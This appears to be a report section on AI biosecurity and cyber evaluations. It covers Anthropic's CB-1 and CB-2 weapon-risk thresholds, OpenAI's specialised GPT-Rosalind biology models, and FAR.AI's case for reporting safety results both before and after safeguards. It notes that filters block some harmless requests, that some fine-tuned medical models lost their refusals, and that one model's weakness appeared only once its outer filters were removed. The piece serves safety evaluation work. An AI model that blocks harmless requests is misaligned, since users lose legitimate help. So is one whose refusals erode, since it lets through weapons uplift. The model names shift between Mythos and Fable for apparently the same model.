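Restrictions on Fable 5.1 vary even within cybersecurity. The model lets every user look for flaws in source code, which programmers need to do to protect their own software, but blocks other cyber tasks that Anthropic considers riskier. Because the new model is more skilled at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, so some harmless and borderline requests are blocked too. Its filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, which has weaker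 cyber skills.

The September results also show capability and behaviour changing together. Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on most capability tests and led on most of Anthropic's life-science benchmarks, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved these responses, so a business that built a product without them could see worse responses from the same model.

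Greater capability did not clearly reduce errors either. Anthropic found that, without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. For a patient who relies on a chatbot, a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer.

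### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic decides how much protection a model needs partly by judging it against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- *CB-1* means that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon.
- *CB-2* means that the model could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity is the main limit on developing new weapons.

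CB-1 and CB-2 differ in whom the model helps and with what task. A model might reach CB-1 by explaining existing knowledge clearly and correcting a beginner's mistakes. To reach CB-2, it would have to contribute what only a few specialists can, so a high score on WMDP or VCT would not be enough.

In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it described its judgement about CB-2 as somewhat uncertain. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical, and has treated recent models as High in biology and chemistry.

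CB-1 is a judgement about what a model could do, and no trial has shown that current models enable beginners to make a weapon. The public laboratory trial used mid-2025 models, which Rodriguez and colleagues found often gave wrong advice. A company still has good reason to apply safeguards before the evidence is complete, as Ho and Berg concluded about Claude Opus 4.

The CB-2 judgement is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic used both human-run and automated evaluations, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* criticises the judgement's dependence on the human-run ones. These can examine open-ended scientific work that a fixed test cannot, but they are slow to repeat and their results depend on who takes part. MCNAIR says the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of, an RNA sequence design task, first appeared in May. If the automated tests don't keep pace with the models, each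 new judgement will depend more on a few experts.

### What specialised training adds

OpenAI trains its GPT-Rosalind models for biology and drug discovery, so testing them can help show whether specialised training increases hazard knowledge more than general progress does. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers the newest model. It keeps four knowledge and troubleshooting tests from the previous version and adds four that involve predicting how biological systems behave.

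The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, allows a fairly clean comparison with GPT-5.5, because OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that this training raised the model's score on a private test of laboratory work from 55.8% to 63.2%. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* also describes broad gains in medicinal chemistry, quantitative biology and solving laboratory problems.

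GPT-Rosalind-5.5's training data was meant to be beneficial, but the model's extra ability extended beyond harmless tests. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of the six tests that OpenAI uses to assess biological and chemical danger, as the dual-use argument would lead us to expect.

The exception was a test of virology troubleshooting, where the specialised model did worse than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology, so its gains elsewhere in biology did not carry over. The model also did much worse than a freely available conventional program at designing DNA sequences for a particular task. These results fit the contingent reading better than the deep one, and suggest that a developer can improve a model's abilities in useful parts of biology without improving them equally in every hazardous part.

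The advantage of specialised training may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general GPT-6 models designed new proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence that the designs attached to five targets. A general model can therefore do this work without specialised training. To measure what specialised training still adds, evaluators would need to compare GPT-Rosalind-6 with the general model it came from, using the same tools and amount of computing.

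The specialised models also differ in what they refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that its general model would decline, while still refusing malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a weapon. No automatic filters blocked answers as the model wrote them. OpenAI protected the service mainly by restricting who could use it. It reviewed each organisation's purpose, governance and security, then monitored use.

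Some of the medical models in MEDHARM had lost their refusals after further training, apparently as a side effect. In GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI reduced refusals on purpose and moved much of the protection to access control. A refusal test would make the model look less safe than GPT-5.5 without measuring access control, the safeguard that matters most. The model's safety depends on whether OpenAI approves the right organisations and notices if one of their employees misuses it.

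### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A single published score can easily mislead when so many versions of the same model are in use. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both before and after they add safeguards.

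Tests run with safeguards in place cannot show whether a model is harmless because it knows little or because the safeguards block harmful answers. The distinction matters if the safeguards fail, someone steals the weights or the developer plans a more capable successor. Tests run without safeguards show what the model could do, but not what an ordinary user can get it to do.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the argument, gives a small chemistry example. The researchers tested four models on WMDP's chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

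| Model | WMDP chemistry, correct | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Knowledge scores alone would not distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, nor would compliance rates alone distinguish it from Gemini 1.5 Pro. FAR.AI used illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which the summary describes as arbitrary. By these limits, o1 is suitable for release through a controlled service if OpenAI keeps the weights secure, while GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards.

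The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used scores from the public versions instead. The scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet look suspiciously low. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 53.2% of WMDP's chemistry questions correctly, which is higher than Gemini's score here and nearly as high as Claude's. The set-ups may have differed, but refusals could also have lowered the two scores. If they did, FAR.AI's conclusion that these models have limited dangerous knowledge is unreliable, and the example supports testing versions without safeguards more strongly than its designers intended.

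FAR.AI found that, as of early 2025, OpenAI had published results for o1 from both before and after safeguards were applied, while Anthropic had reported only results before safeguards and Google only results after them. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of R1. Bowen and colleagues also found that companies used different methods and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy.

FAR.AI proposes that approved government bodies receive results from before and after safeguards are applied, that evaluators use standard methods, and that the public get a minimum amount of information. Companies would not have to publish everything, which partly answers the objection that detailed results could help attackers choose a model. At the least, FAR.AI wants companies to disclose whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

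The weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra appeared only when SecureBio switched off the outer filters and left the model's own safeguards in place. The model refused 0% of the requests with no safeguards and 100% with all of them, as a well-protected model should, so those two results alone would not have exposed the problem. Companies that depend on several layers of protection therefore need to report how well each important layer works without the others.
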